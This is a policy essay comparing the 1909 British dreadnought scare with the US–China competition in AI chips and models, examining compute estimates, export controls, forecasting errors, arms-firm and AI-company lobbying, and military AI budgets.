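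Memory is Huawei's scarcest input. About half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that is easier to get, and about 430,000 others use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025. Chinese manufacturers supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory once the stockpile is gone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

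China also has imported chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gave Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts the smuggled compute through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. Neither estimate of China's share includes chips that foreign companies own abroad and rent to Chinese users.

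The American lead looks much smaller in a count of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected 14.3 million American chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones at the end of 2025. That is like counting pre-dreadnoughts and dreadnoughts together, and CSIS says the gap in compute is larger.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites "one study" estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic has an interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese developers and accuses them of distilling American models. It also needs a large supply of chips, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) observes that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies.

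The Institute for Progress, a think tank that also favours controls, estimated the American advantage in compute made during 2026 alone. With no exports or smuggling, the advantage would be between 21 and 49 times, depending on the arithmetic precision used to measure it. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would reduce it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

| What the estimate compares | American lead | Source |
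|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | About 3 to 1 | CSIS |
| Compute by country where it ended up, since 2022 | About 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Compute available under tighter controls | About 11 to 1 | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output of compute in 2026 | About 26 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Compute made in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 21 to 1 up to 49 to 1 | Institute for Progress |
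| Compute made in 2026, unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2 to 1 up to 6.7 to 1 | Institute for Progress |

Most of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. The United States has a larger lead in new production than in existing stock, so its lead in stock should grow if exports and smuggling stay low. The 11-fold figure is low compared with the estimates for new production, and Anthropic's interest in the policy is not a good reason to think the figure is too high.

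Sales of the H200 could change the balance considerably. The January rule might allow up to a million chips, which the Institute for Progress (2026) put at about four times what China could make that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is higher. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so by that estimate a million of them would add only slightly more computing power than Huawei's production for the year, but this would still roughly double China's new supply.

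### Do controls preserve the lead?

Critics argue that export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry and guarantee it customers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips because of the controls have to make Huawei's work, which may improve the software for everyone else. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, doubt that controls can stop frontier AI from spreading at all.

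Supporters reply that China had decided to build its own chip industry well before 2022. Anthropic points to the Made in China 2025 programme and a state investment fund, which both began years before the controls. The Institute for Progress adds that whatever Washington does, Beijing can create demand for Huawei by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. It also says that Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has.

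For the next few years the supporters have the better case, because Huawei cannot make more chips, however many orders it gets, until Chinese companies can make more memory. Those companies are expanding, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same two years Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine, so the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will start to matter more. American controls also keep advanced lithography machines from SMIC, Huawei's manufacturing partner, and China's own EUV machines will probably not be ready until after 2030. Germany, by comparison, went from almost no suitable slips to 14 in about two years.

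The argument about demand applies to chips, not to the machines that make them. An exported chip gives China more compute for a few years and may take a sale from Huawei, whereas an exported lithography machine would let China make chips for many years. Selling China the machine would be like selling Germany the plant to make turrets instead of a finished turret. A government could therefore allow some sales of older chips while restricting machines, though the H200 estimates suggest that even chip sales could erase much of the lead.

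### Electricity and construction

China has several times the electricity generating capacity of the United States, according to the Institute for Progress. This helps it make up for weaker chips by running more of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts to provide the compute of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas a leading Nvidia chip draws roughly one kilowatt by itself and does the work of several H100s. Even so, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

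Under the scarcest-input rule, extra electricity adds nothing while chips are short. China's spare electricity is like Germany's spare shipbuilding slips in 1909, which were useful only if the government found more money. In the United States, power and building sites could become tighter limits than chips. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures Ferguson cites.

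The balance could change if China began making advanced chips in quantity while American companies ran short of electricity. For these two reasons, a contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, though the contributor expects it to remain well behind in 2027.

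## Misjudging what the rival can build

Early in 1909 British admirals calculated that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 and might have 21, but it had only ten. The admirals had good information about German shipyards, including facts that the German navy had tried to keep secret, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. In 2025 American officials instead underestimated China, forecasting that Huawei would make about a quarter of the AI chips it actually made that year.

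### The British estimate of 1909

Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs Britain's estimate of German shipbuilding capacity from Admiralty papers. Between 1905 and 1908, British naval attachés in Berlin toured the German yards and reported on what they could build. Commander Philip Dumas wrote in 1906 that the yards could complete nine battleships and three battlecruisers in two years and nine months. At Krupp's works in Essen, he saw two huge workshops being built for government orders. In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year once Krupp's new plant was running. The Admiralty put Britain's maximum at six a year.

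These reports caused little alarm at first, because Germany seemed to be keeping to its published timetable. McKenna later told Parliament that the Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion in the winter of 1907–8 but had seen no sign that Germany meant to build early (Hansard, 1909).

Such signs appeared in the autumn of 1908. On 13 October a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had assigned two ships of the 1909 programme about six months early. The new attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added that builders were collecting materials. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to admit Heath or Trevor Dawson, a manager at Vickers who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty. Dawson walked out onto the ice in front of the yard and saw that workers had launched a small cruiser early and begun a large battleship on the empty slip. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020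 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

Germany's programmes through 1909 totalled 13 dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers. The law of 1908 provided for four ships a year, so one more year's programme would bring the total to 17, and a second would bring it to 21. Britain expected to have 18 by the spring of 1912. According to The Spectator (1909), Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that Germany might have 25 by July 1912.

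In March the government asked Parliament for four ships and for the power to order four more. It was considering the extra four because of fears of a secret German programme. In July McKenna announced that Britain would build all eight, and promised the last four by March 1912. Hansard shows that by July he was relying largely on other arguments. He said that Italy and Austria had each announced four dreadnoughts, and that over three years Germany had laid down 11 large armoured ships to Britain's eight. The government ordered the extra four without finding out whether the fears of a secret programme were justified.

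In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten ships, three fewer than Britain had expected even without any acceleration. It did not reach 21 until after the war had begun. Neither of the two ships it had ordered early, the battleship *Oldenburg* and the battlecruiser *Goeben*, entered service early. Hansard (1910) gives the official German completion date for both as 8 April 1912, three years after the normal contract date. Britain also missed its own target, with five of its eight ships still unfinished at the end of March 1912.

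### Where the estimate went wrong

David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating the danger to get more ships. But at the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that he had promised the two contracts the previous autumn. The admirals seem to have believed their own figures. Sir Alfred Winsloe, one of the Sea Lords who ran the navy, gave the same totals of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a fellow officer, whom he had no reason to mislead. An arms manufacturer, H. H. Mulliner, had also warned about Krupp, but Seligmann finds that his warnings added little to the attachés' reports.

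The Admiralty's main error was to treat evidence of what Germany could do as evidence of what it intended to do. Krupp had an ordinary reason to expand, because the law of 1908 required more ships. The Admiralty had also heard an ordinary reason for the early contracts. In August 1908 Fisher told McKenna of a report that Germany would start an extra dreadnought because its dockyards were short of work. Tirpitz later said that Schichau had started early to keep its workers, and that ordering in advance had got him a better price. But he had earlier denied placing any orders ahead of schedule, and Fisher, who no longer trusted him, wrote, "We must have a large margin against lying!"

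The Admiralty also overestimated Germany's building capacity. Slade thought Germany could complete a ship in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months. (*Nassau*'s 27 months ran from the laying of the keel, while the longer figure probably runs from the order.) The German navy changed designs hastily and inspected parts late. The Krupp-Dillinger combine, which made almost all the armour plate, rarely delivered on time. British observers had studied slips and gun factories but knew little about these delays. More money would therefore have sped up German construction less than McKenna's figures for slips and guns suggested.

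The difference in building time was enough to make the forecast wrong. If a ship took two years to build, Germany could order it as late as April 1910 and still have it by April 1912. If it took three years, Germany had to order it by April 1909, so no ship in the 1910 programme would be ready in time.

The Admiralty then presented its worst case as its forecast. Germany could have 17 ships only if it was secretly speeding up its whole programme and its yards were as fast as Slade believed. But Winsloe wrote that Germany "will have" 17. If, for example, the chance of 17 ships was one in ten and Germany would otherwise have 13, the expected number would be 13.4. A cautious government might still prepare for 17, but it should know that this outcome is unlikely.

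Better access could have corrected these errors. Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy's budget for secret work was £500 a year. When Schichau kept Heath out, he wrongly took the refusal as a sign that the yard was hiding its progress. Regular visits would have shown that it was building the *Oldenburg* slowly.

### Why a doubtful estimate can justify building

A minister could think the Admiralty was probably wrong and still vote for the ships. Extra ships are worth ordering when

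*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of being outbuilt without them, *L* is the loss that would follow, and *C* is the cost of the ships. Suppose that four ships cost £8 million and that the loss would be £200 million. The ships are then worth ordering if the chance of being outbuilt is more than 8 ÷ 200, or 4%.

Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, reasoned in much this way in March 1909. He argued that the two countries had unequal stakes (Hansard, 1909). Britain could lose its independence if it was defeated at sea, because Germany had a large army. Britain's own army was too small to threaten Germany's independence, however strong the British navy was. Grey said that when in doubt the government would favour national safety, and that a lack of information could be a reason to build.

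The rule assumes that the extra ships would remove the danger completely. If they only reduced the chance of being outbuilt from 10% to 7%, they would save £6 million on average, less than their £8 million cost. The rule also does not account for the rival's response. If Germany built more ships in reply and Britain then had to buy another four, the cost would double and the required chance would rise to 8%. The size of the loss is also a guess. A minister who put it at £2 billion would need a chance of only 0.4%, so a large enough guess can justify almost any programme.

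A government can sometimes wait for better information without delaying its own program. Grey opposed ordering all eight ships in March because British firms could finish the last of them just as soon if the orders came in July. By waiting, Britain could learn more about German ship numbers and designs while manufacturers expanded their capacity to make gun mountings.

The same figures can be used to estimate roughly what inspection is worth. Suppose the chance of being outbuilt is 10%. A government that cannot find out whether it will be outbuilt should order the ships, at a cost of £8 million. If it could find out in time, it would need them in only one case out of ten, so its average cost would be £0.8 million. Reliable knowledge would therefore be worth up to £7.2 million, more than 14,000 times the navy's annual budget for secret work.

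### Forecasts of Chinese chip output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make only 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He warned Congress not to take comfort from the number, because China was catching up quickly. Others already disputed the estimate. TrendForce, a market research firm, contrasted a similar estimate by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 chips.

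The higher figure was right. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 805,000. The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 shipped, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000.

Stockpiles may explain much of the official error. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and Samsung had sold seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of new controls. Kessler was talking about production capacity, and he was closer to the truth if he meant what China could make from its own parts. But Chinese developers could use every chip that Huawei delivered, whoever had made the parts. Huawei's stockpile mattered a great deal, whereas the stock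 of guns and mountings that the British worried Krupp was building up in 1909 turned out to matter little.

Patel and colleagues were less successful with 2026. They correctly identified high-bandwidth memory as the scarcest input but underestimated Huawei's ability to work around the shortage. They expected Huawei to make fewer chips than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in memory, because Chinese memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's later estimate for Chinese memory is similar, but it expects Huawei to make about six times as many chips in all. Huawei still had some foreign memory, and it designed the 950PR chip to work with a slower kind. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading language models.

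An observer could just as easily have overestimated Huawei. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC, Huawei's manufacturing partner, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. That number, like Slade's eight or nine battleships, describes one part of the production process working at its limit.

Counts of past shipments can disagree too. IDC put total shipments by Chinese chip companies in 2025 at 1.65 million. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.123 million for 2026, an increase of 136%, which implies only about 900,000 for 2025. DIGITIMES covers only high-end chips for cloud computing, so the two firms are probably counting different things.

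### Forecasts of the gap between models

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind have more often been too low. In the same week as Kessler's testimony, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that China was three to six months behind, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. This was defensible at the time, because on Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's improved R1 of late May came close to the o1 model that OpenAI had released nearly six months earlier. But the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, so Sacks was describing a time when China was closer than usual.

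The claims made in 2026 for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 went further, and the more credible estimates put both models months further behind.

| Forecast or claim | Figure given | Later or independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| British Admiralty, German dreadnoughts in April 1912 | 17, perhaps 21 | 10 |
| Kessler, Huawei chips in 2025 | 200,000 at most | About 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei chips in 2025 | 805,000 | About 800,000 |
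| Patel and colleagues, Huawei chips in 2026 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 250,000 to 300,000 | About 240,000, out of 1.5 million in all |
| Sacks, China's lag in June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Nearly 6 months |
| DeepSeek, V4's lag in April 2026 | About 2 months | About 8 months |

American officials underestimated Chinese chips, while enthusiasts overestimated Chinese models, so no single correction would fix both errors. Reducing Kessler's figure because governments tend to exaggerate threats would have been a mistake.

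Observers of AI can also repeat the Admiralty's leap from what a rival can build to what it intends to build. China has capable laboratories, but that does not show that it is racing to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is.

### What outsiders can count

A battleship sat on its slip for many months, where anyone with a view of the shipyard could see it. AI capabilities are harder to measure, and Rendall and colleagues consider existing assessments of them imprecise and often wrong.

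One reason is that benchmarks distinguish less well between models as the models improve. In CAISI's formula, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds 50% of the time, and a model one unit more able succeeds 73% of the time. Models four and five units above the task's difficulty succeed 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. The gap in ability is still one unit, but the gap in scores has shrunk from 23 percentage points to about one. Testers then need harder tasks, and the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Developers may also train their models on published questions, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability.

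Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A Chinese analyst comparing public models would then underestimate the American lead, perhaps by a lot. The nearest naval equivalent would be a fleet of finished dreadnoughts that nobody outside the navy had seen.

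Data centres are easier to find than models, because a large one needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity. An analyst can estimate how many chips a data centre holds by dividing its power use by the power each chip needs. But the result depends on the type of chip. Huawei's data centre at Horinger would have considerably more compute on the same electricity if it held the latest Nvidia chips. A government could also hide compute by spreading it among many smaller sites, and companies can rent it abroad. Epoch AI's wide range for smuggled compute in China gives an idea of how much can escape notice.

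Open-weight models are the easiest to assess because outsiders can run their own tests on them. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading American companies do not, so Washington can assess Chinese models better than Beijing can assess American ones. However, a developer may be able to build more capable models than the ones it publishes.

Analysts can also take finished chips apart, which is how they found that Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Memory supplies are a better guide to chip production than nickel purchases were to shipbuilding. Analysts know how much memory each type of chip needs, whereas Krupp could use nickel in guns or armour for many customers and might not use it for years.

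### Does better intelligence calm a race?

In a speech in March 1909, Grey suggested that the two admiralties exchange figures on their construction, perhaps through their naval attachés. At the time, information from the German navy reached the British navy through the German Foreign Office, the German ambassador and Grey himself. Grey said that this indirect route could never remove suspicion, because neither navy could say that it knew what the other was building.

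The outcome supports him. Germany had told Grey that it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. This was much closer to the truth than the Admiralty's figure of 17, and an inspector could have confirmed it. Accurate information can also prevent wars that start because both sides expect to win. Rendall and colleagues warn that this might happen if two countries judge AI's effect on the balance of power differently.

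The alarm of 1909 began with accurate intelligence. Germany had placed contracts early, and at least one yard had started work. With each new report, the Admiralty became more confident that Germany had a secret programme, though none proved it. For example, a visiting Argentine commission reported about a hundred large naval guns nearing completion at Krupp's works, which was consistent with either a secret programme or the published one. Inspectors also could not have told Britain what Germany would decide later. Grey accepted the German declaration as honest, but pointed out that Germany could still build up its stock of gun mountings and speed up construction if its intentions changed.

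The truth can also be more alarming than what a rival believes. Chinese leaders might put more money into catching up if they learned exactly how strong the unreleased American models are, and American leaders would be unlikely to slow down if they learned that a Chinese company was about to match its American rivals.

In 1909 the Admiralty knew a good deal about contracts, workshops and raw materials, but little about how long Germany took to finish its ships. That information would have been reassuring, so Grey was probably right that exchanging it would have helped. The case for a similar exchange on AI is weaker because independent tests have already corrected some inflated claims about Chinese models, though these tests cover only the models that companies allow outsiders to use.

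## Navies, arms firms and AI companies as the ones who race

Some of the Admiralty's information about German shipyards came from British arms manufacturers, who could expect orders if ministers believed it. But the manufacturers could not start a battleship for the Royal Navy until the cabinet had decided how many to build and Parliament had voted the money. AI companies decide what to build without needing such approval, pay for it from revenue and investment, and then look for customers, including governments.

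### Who decided how many ships to build

Each year the Admiralty proposed a number of ships, the cabinet argued about it, and Parliament voted the money. The argument was unusually bitter in 1909. Asquith had put McKenna in charge of the navy expecting him to resist its demands, as he had at the Treasury. According to Seligmann, the intelligence from Germany changed McKenna's mind, and he risked his career by asking for six ships and then eight. In January the junior Sea Lords signed a statement that Germany was building ships ahead of schedule and threatened to resign together if ministers ignored it. Lloyd George and Churchill led the opposition in the cabinet, while the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

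Arms firms could lobby but had no vote. The Admiralty bought by competitive tender from an official list of firms that could meet its requirements, according to *Armaments Firms, the State*, a study of the British arms industry. The list could also affect foreign orders. In March 1909 Viscount Castlereagh told Parliament that the Coventry Ordnance Works had been unable to bid for a Japanese order for 12-inch guns because it was not listed. McKenna replied that the firm was on the list, though he thought not for guns of that size (Hansard, 1909). *Armaments Firms, the State* also disputes that the state dictated terms as the dominant buyer, and describes growing collaboration between the Admiralty and the big firms.

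In Germany, the Navy Laws set the building programme years ahead, and the parliament (the Reichstag) voted the money. A German officer told the British attaché that private yards would probably prepare material if an order seemed even possible. The Krupp-Dillinger combine had so little competition in armour plate that the navy could hardly make it deliver faster. German firms could therefore start a ship early or finish it late, but they would not build a dreadnought for the navy without an agreed buyer.

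### The Mulliner affair

H. H. Mulliner was managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works. According to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history, the shipbuilders Cammell Laird, Fairfield and John Brown owned the company and had invested heavily in equipment for making naval guns. They needed orders to pay for the equipment.

On 11 May 1906 Mulliner wrote to warn the Admiralty, through a general at the War Office, that Krupp was installing machinery to make large naval guns and mountings quickly. He thought Krupp's output could far exceed all of Britain's. The letter reached the newspapers three years later. According to *Armoury of the World*, a news agency report from June 1909, he thought that either Germany expected to need an immense number of guns or Krupp's directors meant to capture the arms trade of every country that did not make its own arms.

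Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, wrote on Mulliner's letter that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The Admiralty already knew about Krupp's expansion. Krupp often let foreign officers tour its works at Essen, which grew by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908. When Mulliner sent more news in July 1908, Slade, the director of naval intelligence, noted that it only confirmed earlier reports.

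Mulliner believed he had changed government policy. In December 1909 he wrote to newspapers that his interviews with cabinet ministers that February had persuaded the government, the Gisborne Times (1909) reported. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* also gives him a large role, blaming his claims for massive naval spending and added pressure for war. The dates are evidence against both accounts, because the Sea Lords had signed their statement in mid-January, after months of reports from the naval attaché. Mulliner may have helped to win over a few reluctant ministers in February, but the Admiralty had already decided without him.

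Mulliner's company did not profit much at first either. In July 1909 its plant for heavy gun mountings was still idle, and McKenna would say only that he would consider an order when the need arose, according to Hansard. In August Mulliner, who felt that the Admiralty had treated him badly, told his story to *The Times*, and it became an issue in the election of January 1910. McKenna called the charges absurd, and The Spectator (1910) observed that short, inadequate answers tend to prolong a controversy.

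Another arms manufacturer, Trevor Dawson of Vickers, had far more influence. Dawson, who had inspected the Danzig shipyard from the ice, had been a naval officer until 1896. He travelled to Germany at the Admiralty's request and ran agents there. A senior Admiralty official later recalled Dawson and the naval attaché as the two most important sources in 1909. Yet Vickers had at least as much to gain from new battleships as Coventry did, since only Vickers and one other firm had supplied the navy with 12-inch mountings.

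The Admiralty probably trusted Dawson because of his naval background, which was not a good reason to overlook his commercial interest. His reports give a better reason to trust him. He found some suspicious activity at the Blohm und Voss yard in Hamburg, but he also stated that the yard had laid down no warships beyond those already known, which a man who only wanted to sell guns might have left out. The attaché had also raised the alarm months before Dawson's trip, so the Admiralty could compare their accounts. It is sensible to check any supplier's warning about an enemy this way, by looking for someone with no contract at stake who has found the same thing.

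### Companies that decide for themselves

No government ordered GPT-4 or DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI develops its models largely with investors' money, including $13 billion from Microsoft, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The company then sells access to the public and to businesses.

AI companies' spending depends on what shareholders and bondholders expect to get back, whereas Tirpitz's programme depended on how much tax German politicians would raise. Ferguson considers what would happen if Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle spent $9 trillion on capital projects over five years. To earn a 10% return, they would need $900 billion a year in profit after paying for energy and depreciation. He puts the necessary annual revenue at $2.7 trillion, which implies a profit margin of one third, and he doubts that they can earn so much.

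Governments are important customers for some companies. Transformer reports that Palantir, which supplies software to militaries, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and that Scale AI, a data company, received one worth $249 million in 2022. Ferguson quotes a Financial Times report that American forces used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, alongside Palantir's Maven system in their operations against Iran in 2026.

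The Pentagon has less control over an AI supplier than the Admiralty had over its shipyards. Vickers did not expect a say in where the navy sent its battleships. In March 2026, according to Derisky Business' *Who Will Make Money on AI* (2026), the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over who decides how the military uses AI.

Washington could control the companies through regulation, but in the first half of 2026 it mostly chose not to. The White House asked Congress in March not to create a new regulator for AI. In June, President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, but they may refuse.

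### Naval budgets and AI budgets

In 1912, Britain spent about £45 million on its navy, roughly 2% of national income, and Germany spent about 460 million marks (£23 million), roughly 1%.

Ferguson puts the four companies' capital spending at $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years, an average of $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. The Pentagon spends roughly 1% of the defence budget on AI, according to a summary of podcast host Luisa Rodriguez's October 2025 interview with Paul Scharre, a military AI specialist at CNAS. The table assumes a defence budget of $900 billion and an American national income of $32 trillion.

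| Spending | Amount a year | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| British navy, 1912 | About £45 million | About 2% |
| German navy, 1912 | About £23 million | About 1% |
| Capital spending by four American companies, five-year average | $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion | 2.5% to 5.6% |
| Pentagon spending on AI, about 2026 | About $9 billion | About 0.03% |

The lower end of the companies' range is probably closer to the truth for 2026, because their spending is still rising. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing or for buildings in other countries. Even so, the four companies' spending may be as large a share of American national income as the Royal Navy's was of Britain's. The Pentagon's AI spending, as a share of national income, is about a seventieth of the Royal Navy's.

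### Is military spending on AI large enough for an arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argued that competition in AI was not an arms race. It used a 1979 definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which an arms race involves abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries. The countries must have roughly comparable strength and closely connected foreign policies, and the growth must come from military competition between them, not from domestic causes. Military spending normally grows by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 25%.

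Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget.

The newer figure of 1% does not change the result. In the interview, Scharre still rejected the idea of a spending race and described an "adoption competition" over which military can use the technology better.

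AI spending on its own has grown fast enough to pass Wallace's threshold, but Wallace measured total military spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, an increase of about 31% a year before inflation. Bloomberg's $5 billion evidently covers a broader category. If AI is 1% of the military budget and everything else grows by 4%, AI spending would have to increase sevenfold in one year to bring total growth to 10%.

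A test based on total spending can miss a race in one kind of weapon if a government pays for it by cutting spending on others. Applying the threshold to military AI alone would be fairer, but China's spending on it would also have to pass, and that figure is much harder to find.

The other objection is that Scharre left out private companies, which do most of the spending. He anticipated this, arguing that including them would raise the total but weaken the case for calling it an *arms* race, because most of their money does not go into weapons. The Pentagon's plans make this answer less convincing than it was in 2021. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the memorandum describes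 "a race" fuelled by commercial innovation. A military that adopts commercial models benefits from billions of dollars of spending outside its own budget.

Wallace's condition about causes is a better reason to exclude most private spending. Private spending belongs in the total only to the extent that it depends on the rivalry with China, and that part is probably small. If every Chinese AI developer closed tomorrow, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers and would probably spend nearly as much as before. By contrast, if Germany had stopped building battleships in 1909, Britain would have had much less reason to order eight.

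But domestic causes also affected the naval race. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) summarises an essay by the historian Lawrence Freedman on how domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real strategic need. The campaign for eight ships fits his description, so a strict reading of Wallace would exclude some British dreadnoughts as well.

### Selling the race with China

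*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, argues that technology companies have used the prospect of a Chinese victory in the AI race to seek government contracts, weaker regulation and other favourable policies. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper, and one of its co-authors also set out the argument in Transformer.

In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

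This is close to what Mulliner did, since both men told officials about a rival's preparations while seeking government money for their own companies. But Mulliner was right about Krupp's new workshops, and the Admiralty had its own witnesses.

Companies have also used the argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovations such as facial recognition could let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, partly to argue for looser copyright rules on training data. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder, makes a similar case against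 regulation and had raised more than $125 million by June 2026, according to Ferguson.

The companies disagree about selling advanced chips abroad. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said selling them to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Nvidia also argues that America wins by selling widely. Each position suits the company that holds it, though that does not make the position wrong.

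The companies reply that the competition is real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects their statements to the government. OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", Google wrote of a "global AI competition", and Anthropic pointed to China's work on powerful systems with civilian and military uses. They have evidence for this. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Chinese models are only months behind. Ferguson adds that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have already used Claude in cyberattacks.

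Critics answer that the Chinese government has different priorities. Its main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

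If the race with China is mainly commercial, it is a reason to subsidise research or build power stations, but a poor reason to reject safety tests that might delay a model by a few weeks, unless a lead that short could decide the race.

Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million and funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy. Transformer discloses this, and the article criticises the influence of those groups as well as that of Trump's allies.

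### Two races that feed each other

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage claiming that the only actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies. But the two races Ferguson describes, one among companies and one between the United States and China, drive each other.

The rivalry between the United States and China speeds up the companies' race. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, American policy came to support American companies pursuing AGI while using export controls to slow China. The rivalry also weakens regulation. In May 2026 Trump postponed an earlier version of his order on reviewing new models because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Without common rules, a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and antitrust law makes it risky for companies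 to agree to slow down.

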